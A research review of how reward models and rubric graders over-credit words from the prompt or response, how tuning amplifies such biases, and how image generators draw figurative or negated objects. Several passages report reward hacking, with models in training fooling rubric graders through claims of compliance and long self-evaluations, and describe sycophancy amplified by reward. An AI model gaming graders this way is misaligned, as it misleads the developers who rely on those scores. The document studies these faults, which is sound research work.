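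An older test uses similar prompts instead of random ones. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Contrast Instructions*, which pairs questions such as what "RAM" and what "ROM" stand for. Given one question, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the right answer above the other question's answer 53.6% of the time. Given one answer, it matched the right question 49.4% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and the researchers got about 82%. In one example about colour models, the word "subtractive" appears in the prompt and the right answer but not in the wrong answer, so a program that counted shared words would choose correctly. These early reward models were failing for some reason other than too much attention to the prompt's wording.

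### Words that score well under any prompt

A reward model can give too little weight to the prompt and still give too much to particular words in the response. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens each) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two models from the same developer ranked the tokens very differently. One gave high scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the other put "freedom" first. The first model's lowest-scoring tokens included slurs and words for violence, while the second's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, which the researchers think is because those words appeared often in rejected training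 examples.

Negative words moved up when the question asked for the *worst* thing ever. But some words scored well under both questions, including "sonder", a recent coinage for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and for many of the models this remained true after the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative the words were. The rankings cover one-word answers, which are far from ordinary use, so they can't show how much a single word changes the score of a whole paragraph.

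*Sparse autoencoders* can help show what a reward model responds to in longer answers. These are small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few *features* from a large set, many of which correspond to something recognisable. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 blog post, applies them to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the reward, and removing the features for those phrases lowered it again, though often not all the way. Web addresses lowered the reward. A commenter traced this to the training data, where "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. The model was small and its data poor, and the post's author would be surprised to find the same faults in the reward model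 behind ChatGPT.

The reward model in *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), which scores a chatbot's suggested follow-up queries, gave too much weight to particular words and too little to the user's query. Suggestions that began with "Make", "Use", "Add" or "Provide" scored far higher than those that began with near-synonyms, and replacing one favoured word could sharply lower the score. The same generic suggestions also scored well for unrelated user queries. However, the favoured words were in the response, while the hypothesis concerns salient words in the prompt.

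### Neglect and echo at the same time

A reward model could make little use of the prompt and still interpret it literally. Suppose it scores two farewell poems for Dana, one about her dependability and one full of geology puns. If the first is much better written, it scores higher under almost any prompt. If the two are equally well written, a bonus of 0.2 for repeating "rock" from the prompt puts the second ahead. A swapped-prompt test would correctly show that the prompt contributes little to most score gaps, but not that this small contribution depends on a repeated word.

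Some evidence suggests that reward models can neglect much of a question yet still be sensitive to its details. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes tests on reasoning problems in which cutting the question short changed the rewards least, while altering its numbers or shuffling it disrupted them badly. A worked solution usually repeats the facts it needs, so a model can assess it quite well without the question, but an altered number contradicts the solution and changes the reward. Because the numbers in such a problem determine the answer, sensitivity to them is sensible and not a sign of over-literalness.

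Shinoda and colleagues tested echo more directly. They measured *overlap*, the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt, and divided RewardBench pairs by whether the better response had higher or lower overlap than the worse one. A model that favours echo should be more accurate when the better response repeats more of the prompt. The table gives the accuracy for each group in per cent, and makes the same comparison for length.

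| Reward model | Better response repeats more | Better response repeats less | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 92.2 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| FsfairX (7B) | 79.5 | 82.5 | 95.1 | 77.9 |
| INF (70B) | 97.4 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 95.7 |

Two models score echo slightly higher and one scores it slightly lower. Differences this small could come from the pairs themselves. FsfairX's bias towards length is several times larger. When the three models were used to pick the best and worst of five responses, the best had more overlap with the prompt in 55% to 56% of pairs, where 50% would mean no connection. Relevant answers naturally repeat some of the prompt, so part of the excess over 50% is probably justified. After DPO on these choices, the average overlap in answers from Google's Gemma 2 went from 0.27 to at most 0.29, while their length grew by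 16% to 26%.

This is the best evidence on echo in ordinary reward models, and it suggests a weak effect. But the measure gives "the" as much weight as "rock", so averaging could hide a strong bias that applies only to vivid words in figurative prompts. None of these studies compared equally good responses that differed only in whether they repeated a misleading word from the prompt.

For comparison, *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a scorer that measures only word overlap with the instruction, so a response that copies the instruction gets a perfect score. When this scorer was used to pick the best of several responses, results on IFEval, a test of instruction following, got worse as the number of candidates grew. Trained reward models are clearly better than that. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) traces the reward token by token for answers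 to "What is the capital of Italy?", using a reward model trained to give meaningful scores to partial answers. The score jumped when "Rome" appeared but fell when the answer continued with "GA", which turned it into Rome, Georgia, so in this example at least, the right keyword was not enough to secure the reward.

### Rubric graders

Many developers now use a language model as a judge and give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. With the requirements written out, the judge should be less likely to overlook them. But it may credit a response with meeting a requirement that the response only mentions.

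*OPD Before RL* (2026) documents this fault. The researchers used keywords to find responses that claimed to be correct or to comply with the rubric. These responses came from models in training, which had an incentive to find such claims. The language model Qwen3-32B then regraded the responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The researchers then removed further credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading. The new instructions made two changes at once and may have made the judge too strict, so the whole drop can't be attributed to empty claims. Still, the drop is much larger than any effect Shinoda and colleagues found for overlap. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a similar case, in which models fooled the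 graders by writing long evaluations of their own work.

The criteria themselves can be too literal. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that when a language model writes an underspecified criterion, a response can satisfy the stated conditions without having the intended quality. For example, the criterion "refers to Dana as a rock" would reward the geology puns even if the judge understood the idiom. A better criterion can prevent this. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the example of a company description that must use the word "innovation" at least three times. One answer does so while reporting that the products break and the customers leave. It passes a keyword check but could score lower under a rubric that also includes coherence and genuine sentiment.

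## How optimisation enlarges a small bias towards words

The reward models that Shinoda and colleagues tested only slightly favoured responses that repeat the prompt. Such a small bias could be harmless if developers used a reward model only to evaluate a finished language model. During training, however, the reward model scores a great many outputs and the algorithm adjusts the language model after each batch, so a small difference in score can become a large difference in behaviour.

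### Reward minus a charge for drifting

Most preference tuning tries to raise the average reward without letting the model drift too far from its starting point. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the *reference model*, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The *KL divergence* measures how much the policy differs from the reference model. Each output sampled from the policy has a ratio, the policy's probability of producing it divided by the reference model's, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy produces more outputs that the reference model rarely would. The constant β sets how heavily the policy is penalised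 for this divergence. Developers include the penalty to preserve the abilities the model already has.

The best policy under this goal has an exact formula:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

The original probability of each output y is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Z is the number that makes the probabilities for the prompt x add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

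### A score with two parts

Suppose a scorer gives some credit for meeting the intent and some for showing the salient word:

r = a × (intent met) + b × (salient word realised)

Each bracket is 1 if the output does the thing and 0 if it doesn't. Real scorers are messier, and the numbers below are illustrations, not measurements. A boulder card with no warmth scores b, and a warm card with no rock scores a. Dividing the probability of one by that of the other removes Z and leaves

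new odds of the literal card = old odds × exp((b − a) / β)

Say the generator starts with one boulder card for every nine warm ones. The table shows the share of boulder cards after tuning.

| β | Boulder card scores 0.2 higher | Warm card scores 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.2% |

At a β of 0.1, moving from 10% to 45% boulders adds 0.07 to the average reward and 0.04 to the penalty. Moving from 10% to 100% would add 0.18 to the reward but 0.23 to the penalty, so the penalty stops the drift partway. Halving β halves the penalty, which lets the drift continue most of the remaining way to 100%.

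In this model, tuning makes boulder cards more common only if b is larger than a. Even if a scorer gives the rock much more credit than Dana's colleagues would, tuning still makes boulder cards less common as long as the scorer gives even more credit for meeting the intent.

A warm card with a small boulder in the corner scores a + b, which is higher than the plain warm card's score whenever b is above zero. If b and β are both 0.1, the odds of the card with the boulder over the plain one rise 2.7-fold. Optimising against a scorer that ranks intent first could therefore still add needless rocks to otherwise good cards.

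The final share also depends on the starting rate. If only one card in a thousand had a boulder at first, the same gap of 0.2 and a β of 0.1 would raise the share to just 0.7%.

### The same mechanism with real reward models

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a related fault, in which a model endorses a user's false belief. They prove that tuning increases such a behaviour exactly when the starting model's outputs that show it have a higher average exp(r/β), where r is the reward, than those that don't. This differs slightly from having a higher average reward, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores.

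Suppose every warm card scores 0.5, while 90% of boulder cards score 0.4 and the other 10%, which have especially striking pictures, score 0.9. Boulder cards then average 0.45, less than warm cards. With a β of 0.5, their share falls from 10% to 9.6%. With a β of 0.1, which means stronger optimisation, it rises to 39%, and nearly all of those cards have striking pictures. A check of average scores could therefore miss a bias that strong optimisation would amplify.

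The researchers then tested the mechanism on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then sampled several responses to each prompt from an ordinary assistant model and kept the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it, and less common on the others.

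That is good evidence that the direction of the scorer's bias determines the direction of the change, at least for agreement with false beliefs. To test the same thing for salient words, one would measure how often a scorer rates the literal output higher on figurative prompts.

### Picking the best of several outputs

The selection method in that test is called *best-of-n*. It needs no training, although developers can use it to make training data, as Meta did for Llama 2. If a fraction p of outputs are literal and the scorer always ranks a literal output first, the selected output is literal unless all n samples happen to be intended ones:

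literal share = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of outputs are literal to begin with, the selected output is literal 34% of the time for n = 4 and 81% of the time for n = 16. These numbers are again illustrations, since they assume that the scorer always puts a literal output first, which a real scorer would not do. The size of the gap in scores has no effect here, so a scorer that scores the boulder 0.001 higher selects it as often as one that scores it 0.2 higher.

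Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people's true preferences, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised against the smaller ones. As optimisation increased, the smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. This happened with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found a similar split in image generation. Tuning a generator on CLIP alone raised its CLIP score but lowered its scores on two measures of human preference.

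The early rise could hide growing over-literalness. If most test prompts resemble "a red bicycle", a generator that learns to include more of the requested objects will improve on average, even as it gets worse on the few prompts that mention a rock that shouldn't appear in the output.

### Tiny gaps and full-sized advantages

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common algorithm for tuning both language models and image generators, takes less account of the size of a score gap than the exponential formula does. The policy produces a group of outputs for one prompt, often eight, and the scorer rates them. GRPO then turns each score into an *advantage*:

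advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose three warm cards score 0.700 and a boulder card scores 0.704. The average is 0.701 and the standard deviation is about 0.0017, so the boulder card gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each warm card gets −0.58. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would produce exactly the same advantages. (Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently and gets 1.5 in both cases.)

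Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that in a group of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie. They also show that, for questions with two possible answers and very large groups, training settles where the higher-scoring answer has a guaranteed minimum share that depends on β but not on the score gap. With a β of 0.04, the default in a popular software library, they expect the reward to largely override the reference model's preferences.

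Scores this close together often differ by chance, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies that noise. But random errors favour the boulder in some groups and the warm card in others, so they partly cancel over many groups, whereas even a tiny consistent bias towards the boulder pushes in the same direction every time.

Amplification doesn't always do damage. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recommend films and books by rewarding titles that people had suggested for the same request. If the reward is the fraction of people who named a title, GRPO can give a title named by one person in 40 the same advantage as a title named by all 40. One model drifted wildly under this reward. But another did about as well with this reward as with one that avoids the problem, once the researchers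 controlled the length of the lists. They describe the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

### Pref-GRPO and win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this normalisation for reward hacking in image generators and call the effect an *illusory advantage*. They tuned the open generator FLUX.1-dev against two scorers that often give similar pictures nearly equal scores. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the pictures became oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures became unnaturally dark, but more slowly. HPSv2's scores were closer together, which fits the explanation, though the two scorers could differ in many other ways.

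Their alternative has a judge compare every pair of pictures in the group. A picture's reward is its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons it wins, and GRPO normalises the win rates as before. With eight pictures per prompt, computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step, up from 3.

The new method also uses a different judge, so the researchers ran a version that kept UnifiedReward's scores and only converted them into win rates. That alone greatly reduced the darkening. On their own test of how well pictures follow prompts, the results were:

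| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 |

Win rates made training more stable, but most of the improvement in following prompts came with the new judge.

Converting scores to win rates preserves their order, so a card that scores highest because of a salient word would still get the largest push. The boulder card that scored 0.704 would win all three of its comparisons, and the tied warm cards would win none. The win rates would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the boulder's advantage would again be 1.73. If the scores were 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.710, with the boulder on top, using win rates would reduce its advantage from 1.70 to 1.34.

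In the experiments in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models picked up a judge's preference between two animals, such as sloths and lemurs, from the judge's scores. In two settings, the part of the reward that carried the preference accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance, and removing that part stopped the transfer. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference to the transfer in the two settings where this was tested. A pairwise judge therefore helps with salient words only if it puts the intended output first more often.

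### When the word and the intent agree

If every training prompt resembles "a red bicycle", following the prompt's meaning and drawing the things it names both receive the same reward, a + b, so the policy could learn either rule.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in simulated mazes. A mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese that was usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner worked almost as well as going to the cheese. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In another version, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of the mazes was enough for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese.

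By their proof, if the two goals conflict in 1% of training cases, a policy that gets all of those cases wrong loses at most 1% of the attainable reward. Training that stops within 1% of the optimum can therefore settle on the wrong goal, although the proof doesn't establish that it will.

The reward in these mazes was always correct, so even an accurate scorer could produce an over-literal model if figurative prompts are rare in training. Adding more figurative prompts would help only if the scorer judges them correctly. If it gives the boulder card the higher score, each added prompt further trains the model to draw boulders.

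The rule a policy learns depends partly on which rules are easy to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over a hundred small maze agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then had them choose between pairs of other objects. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour, although either would have identified the original target. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage with a different target, and could hinder the learning of new ones. By analogy, a habit of following conspicuous words could survive later tuning that rewards following the user's intent. But these agents started with no knowledge, whereas a language model may have learned thousands of idioms in pretraining, which could make the intended reading easier to learn.

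### A rewarded word that spread

The transfer link requires a habit to spread beyond the prompts where training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents such a spread in ChatGPT, though it concerns a word in the model's answers rather than in users' instructions. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in unrequested metaphors.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. One training reward was meant to encourage this playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets staff examined, that reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words.

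Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those samples, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. The rate without the instructions was lower to begin with, so this rise added fewer mentions, but it shows that the habit wasn't confined to the setting where it was rewarded.

Reusing the model's own writing may have spread the habit further. When developers include a model's outputs in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the next model learns the habit by imitation, without needing a reward for it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had.

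## Image generators that draw words not meant to be drawn

In the last section's worked example, the generator drew a boulder on one retirement card in ten before any tuning. Released generators make this kind of mistake far more often when a prompt mentions something that doesn't belong in the picture. Several studies from 2026 measure how often this happens with figures of speech, negations and things a character only imagines. They all tested finished generators, so their evidence about the cause is indirect.

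### Figures of speech

In a figurative comparison, the *tenor* is the thing being described and the *vehicle* is the thing it is compared to. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) gives the example "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up". The island is the tenor and belongs in the picture, while the dragon is the vehicle and should affect only the island's outline. On the retirement card, Dana is the tenor and the rock is the vehicle.

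Ma and colleagues call the mistake *figurative vehicle intrusion* (FVI). For a prompt x and a picture I, they define it as

FVI(x, I) ⇔ ∃ c ∈ C(x) : ¬O(c) ∧ G(c)

C(x) is the set of concepts the prompt mentions. O(c) means that concept c should exist as an object in the scene, and G(c) means that c is recognisable in the picture. Intrusion occurs when at least one mentioned concept should not be an object in the scene but is visible anyway. A check that tests only whether every mentioned concept is visible uses G but not O, so it can't detect intrusion.

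Their benchmark, VISTA, contains 1,930 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. About a third are similes, and the rest are metaphors and idioms. To grade a picture, a language model answers four multiple-choice questions about it, each worth 0 to 3 marks. The questions ask whether the tenor is still there, whether the vehicle stays out, whether the scene is coherent and whether the figurative meaning comes across. After rescaling each answer to run from 0 to 1, the researchers combine them:

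V-Score = 100 × (0.3 × tenor + 0.3 × vehicle left out + 0.2 × coherence + 0.2 × meaning)

Twelve people graded 30 of the pictures with the same questions, and their average scores ranked the pictures in almost the same order as the model's scores did (a rank correlation of 0.94).

Five generators each drew one picture per prompt for 193 of the prompts. For leaving out the vehicle, 33.6% of the pictures got full marks and 57.9% scored 0 or 1. More than 70% got full marks on each of the other three questions. So the generators usually kept the island and conveyed the meaning, but often drew the dragon as well.

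The generators had been told to use the sentence's figurative meaning as guidance. Ma and colleagues also tried adding a general warning against "overliteralizing figurative or poetic language", but this barely changed the scores for leaving out the vehicle. Those scores rose with VISTA-Guard, a tool that identifies the vehicle for the generator. But the grading was strict, and even an icon or a symbolic motif counted as showing the vehicle.

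*Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, based on an object detector. The researchers had language models write similes around 80 kinds of object that the detector can find, and kept 1,576 of the similes. The detector found the vehicle (the object that something is compared to) in 29.8% of the pictures from Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, 34.9% of those from FLUX.1-dev and 61.4% of those from Qwen-Image. Three annotators then rated 500 of the pictures. The more clearly the vehicle was visible, the worse they tended to rate the picture's match to the sentence (a correlation of −0.60). This suggests that people also regard the extra objects as errors, which is how the researchers define them.

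### Words that the prompt rules out

With figurative prompts, people can disagree about whether a discreet dragon does any harm. Negation leaves less room for doubt. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, wrote prompts in pairs. One prompt might put an ambulance on a rural highway, while the other says that there isn't one. Three image-recognition models estimate how strongly the ambulance is present in each picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the benchmark uses the middle estimate. The *negation sensitivity index* is

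NSI = presence with the positive prompt − presence with the negated prompt

A generator that always followed the negation would score close to 1, and one that ignored it would score 0. The three open-weight generators scored at most 0.038. For FLUX.2, the best of them, the average presence was about 0.65 with prompts to include the thing and 0.61 with prompts to leave it out. Two closed models, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, scored about 0.09.

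A low index could mean that the object appears in both pictures or in neither, so the researchers also sorted the pairs by outcome. Depending on the generator, the object was clearly present under both prompts in 8% to 19% of pairs. In five of about 456,000 pairs from the open generators, the object was clearly present only under the prompt that ruled it out. The word "no" therefore usually has very little effect, and it hardly ever has the opposite of its intended effect.

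The 8% to 19% range is probably much too low. The automatic method left 62% to 74% of pairs unclassified because the object scored below the threshold for "present" even when the prompt asked for it. One of the three recognition models was CLIP, whose scores stay in a narrow band below that threshold. When people judged 600 pairs from two of the open generators, they found the object present under both prompts in 59.8% of them. They also counted 6.2% as successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic method. The index is therefore more useful for comparing generators than for estimating how often an unwanted object would appear.

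Elfatairy and colleagues also tested eleven image generators on 4,800 prompts, with four pictures for each. The prompts negated a property or a relation but kept the object, as in "a non-red cup". Nine of the eleven generators did worse with one negated requirement than with one positive requirement. Accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% to 31.3%, while accuracy on whether two objects were near each other hardly changed (45.8% and 43.2%). In 41.5% of all failures to meet a requirement, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden.

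The result for colours suggests that naming a colour makes the generator more likely to draw it. Cups come in many colours, so a generator that ignored "non-red" should usually pass by chance. A control prompt that left out the colour would have settled the point, but the researchers did not run one.

### Imagined and hidden things

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, did run such a control. They treat figures of speech and negation as two cases of a wider problem, *over-realization*, in which a generator draws something that the prompt mentions but does not call for. They also cover things that exist only in a character's mind, such as a tiger that a hiker believes is nearby, and things out of sight, such as writing on the far side of a whiteboard. One of their examples closely resembles the boulder card. The prompt described an unexplained expense as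 "a red flag" during an audit meeting, and Google's Nano Banana drew a red flag.

Across 698 prompts, the eight generators drew something that was mentioned but not meant to be shown in 41% to 73% of their pictures. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept a handwritten prompt only if Gemini had failed on it at least once in three attempts. They therefore also used 397 prompts written by real users, chosen only by their wording. On those prompts, the rates were 28% for figurative prompts, 51% for imagined things, 60% for negations and 80% for hidden things.

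Many of the figurative errors were mild. For "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", one picture had a tiger on the team's emblem. Huang and colleagues call this *silent* over-realization because the picture still makes sense. They call it *disruptive* when the picture doesn't, as with a coach who has a tiger's head. On their own figurative prompts, 7% to 28% of pictures had disruptive errors and another 25% to 40% had silent ones. The disruptive figure is a safer estimate of how often the picture fails the user, since somebody who wanted a lively poster might welcome the emblem.

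As a control, the researchers replaced the suspect word with a blank and generated the pictures again. The object then appeared in at most 9% of pictures for every generator and type of prompt. So in most cases, the object had appeared because of the word itself rather than the rest of the scene.

The study also measured attention inside three open generators. The words for an unwanted object received 83% to 90% as much attention as the same words in a prompt that asked for the object. One such pair of prompts described a vest "as green as a cucumber" and a green vest on a man holding a cucumber. Words such as "no", "like" and "imagines", which signal that the object should not be drawn, received less attention than ordinary words. Attention is an imperfect guide to influence, as the section on reward models explained, but here pictures were more likely to show the unwanted object when its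 words received more attention.

### Scorers that favour the wrong picture

These pictures often score well on automatic checks. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write five TIFA-style questions about each of 40 prompts, without telling it which word was the vehicle. Of 200 pictures, 168 got a perfect score, and the scores had almost no correlation with V-Score (−0.04). If a question is about a dragon, a picture gets a point for showing one. GPT-Image-2 ranked first of the five generators on this check and fourth on V-Score.

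Scorers that don't ask questions have a similar fault. In the simile study, Wang and colleagues found that CLIPScore and PickScore tended to be higher when the vehicle was more visible (correlations of 0.38 and 0.34). Both scores barely correlated with how well people thought the picture matched the sentence (−0.04 and −0.03).

Huang and colleagues compared pictures generated from the same prompt, as best-of-n and GRPO do. The pairs came from one generator, and only one picture in each pair over-realized something. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 each scored the faulty picture higher in 64% to 66% of the pairs. This is direct evidence that these scorers tend to give higher scores to over-realized pictures, although the results combine figurative prompts with the other types.

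For negated prompts, VQAScore averaged 0.85 for pictures that left the object out and 0.32 for those that included it, which fits its good record on negation. For figurative prompts, it averaged 0.75 for pictures without the vehicle and 0.74 for those that included it, whether disruptively or silently. Its success with negation evidently doesn't carry over to figures of speech. Claude Opus 5, which the researchers used as a judge, did better, giving higher average marks to pictures that left the object out for every type of prompt except those about imagined things.

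### The same fault in 2022

Literal and misplaced meanings were already a known problem in early image generators. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, gave DALL-E 2, OpenAI's generator at the time, prompts containing a word with two senses, and it drew both senses in 80.3% of the pictures. The prompt "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium", which a person would read in only one sense, produced both the animal and a wooden bat in 11 of 12 pictures.

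Properties also leaked from one object to another. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish all 12 times, while the control prompt, "a fish and an ingot", never did. Across six such pairs of prompts, the leaked property appeared in 97.2% of pictures, against 15.2% for the controls. In ten other pairs, one object changed another, as when "a zebra and a street" produced pedestrian crossings. This happened in 92.5% of pictures, against 6.6% for the controls. The researchers chose these prompts to provoke the fault, so the figures don't show how common it was in ordinary use.

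The leak also occurred when the prompt didn't include the word "crane". A prompt for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird" and a construction site produced both kinds of crane. So at least some of these errors come from associations between concepts, not only from the model matching the prompt's words one by one.

### Whether tuning could be the cause

DALL-E 2 appeared before PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, which all date from 2023. If tuning against such scorers had created the problem, later generators should be much worse. In the VISTA results, they are not:

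| Generator | Mean V-Score | Full marks for leaving out the vehicle | Full marks for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 77.4 | 32.3% | 69.8% |
| DALL-E 3 | 78.9 | 35.4% | 72.9% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 79.1 | 31.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 78.9 | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Grok Imagine | 79.3 | 35.8% | 69.9% |

The mean scores understate differences in literalness, because a picture that is perfect except for an obvious dragon still gets 70. The share of pictures with full marks for leaving out the vehicle measures literalness more directly, and it has hardly changed either. But with about 193 pictures per generator, each share has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way, which could hide a moderate change. The figures for coherence are also nearly flat, even though generators have improved greatly since 2022, so the test may not be very sensitive to differences between them. The results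 show that the symptom is older than today's preference tuning, but tuning could still affect it.

Other comparisons seem to point in the opposite direction. In the simile study, Qwen-Image drew the vehicle about twice as often as the older Dreamlike. Elfatairy and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, met a single negated requirement more often than the much newer FLUX.2-klein-9B (44.1% against 29.0%), but met a single positive requirement much less often (36.1% against 72.8%). A generator that often fails to make a cup red when asked will also often satisfy, by accident, a request for a cup that isn't red. Rassin and colleagues suspected the same thing in 2022, when two weaker generators seemed to have less trouble with double meanings than DALL-E 2. Better prompt following could therefore make literal errors more visible, whether it came from tuning, better captions or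 a stronger text encoder.

Pretraining is a rival explanation. Captions mostly describe what their pictures show, so a generator trained on them could learn to draw whatever the prompt mentions before any scorer has rated its output. Ma and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary captions contain little figurative or subjective language, which would leave few examples of words that a generator should not draw. None of these studies tested this explanation by training generators on different captions, but it explains DALL-E 2's errors more easily than preference tuning does.

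The text encoder is another possible source of over-literal images. Many generators encode the prompt with CLIP, which has trouble with negation. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) also reports this weakness in three pretrained versions of CLIP. It could make a generator literal even if nobody used CLIP to score its pictures. But replacing the encoder may not be enough. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained on negated captions, its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions also ran with slightly different settings, so even that small gain may not come from the encoder.

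In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) attribute these failures to associations learned in training. In their example, a prompt for "a bakery with no bread" still produces bread because bakeries and bread are so closely linked, whereas a generator can easily leave bread out of an ordinary room. This probably explains some failures, but not most of those that Huang and colleagues found, because the objects would have kept appearing in their blank-word control if the scene alone were responsible. One generator in their study, OmniGen2, even drew a horse in a bathroom when the prompt asked for "no horse anywhere in the scene".

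Comparisons between released generators are also hard to interpret because many commercial services have a language model rewrite the prompt first, which could make a service seem less literal without any change to its generator. Huang and colleagues tried two of these rewriters on five open generators. Excluding prompts about hidden things, Ideogram's rewriter removed 58% of the errors and Qwen's removed 21%. The difference came mainly from whether the rewriter deleted the unwanted word. If it only stated that the object should be absent, the generator still tended to draw it.

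Tuning could still worsen an inherited tendency if the generator produces both kinds of picture and the scorer rates the literal one higher. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that generators often produce both. When a picture contained the vehicle, they tried up to five new random starting points and stopped at the first picture without it, which reduced Qwen-Image's rate of drawing the vehicle from 61.4% to 24.4%. In Huang and colleagues' paired comparisons, three common scorers rated the literal picture higher more often than not. The nearly flat VISTA results are compatible with tuning having made the tendency worse, because better language understanding could have reduced literal errors while tuning added new ones.

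## What happens when image generators are trained on alignment scores

The effect of tuning is easiest to see when researchers test one generator before and after tuning it on a known scorer. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) did this with four rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, and other teams have made similar comparisons with one or two. In two of these experiments, tuning made words from the prompt too prominent in the picture. But scores mostly rose on a test that requires inference beyond the prompt's words.

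### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues tuned the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that generates a picture as a sequence of tokens. They trained four copies of each version. One was trained on scores from HPSv2, the preference scorer, another on scores from the object detector Grounding DINO, and a third on both. The fourth was trained on scores from ORM, a multimodal model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether a picture fully matches its prompt. Over the roughly 3,000 training steps, Hong and colleagues also rated the pictures with eight scorers, most of which were not used for training in any given run.

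Each copy improved mainly on the measures closest to its own reward. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that scorer's ratings but lowered the ratings for aesthetics and human preference. Training on HPSv2 did the reverse, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the mixture of rewards produced smaller, steadier gains.

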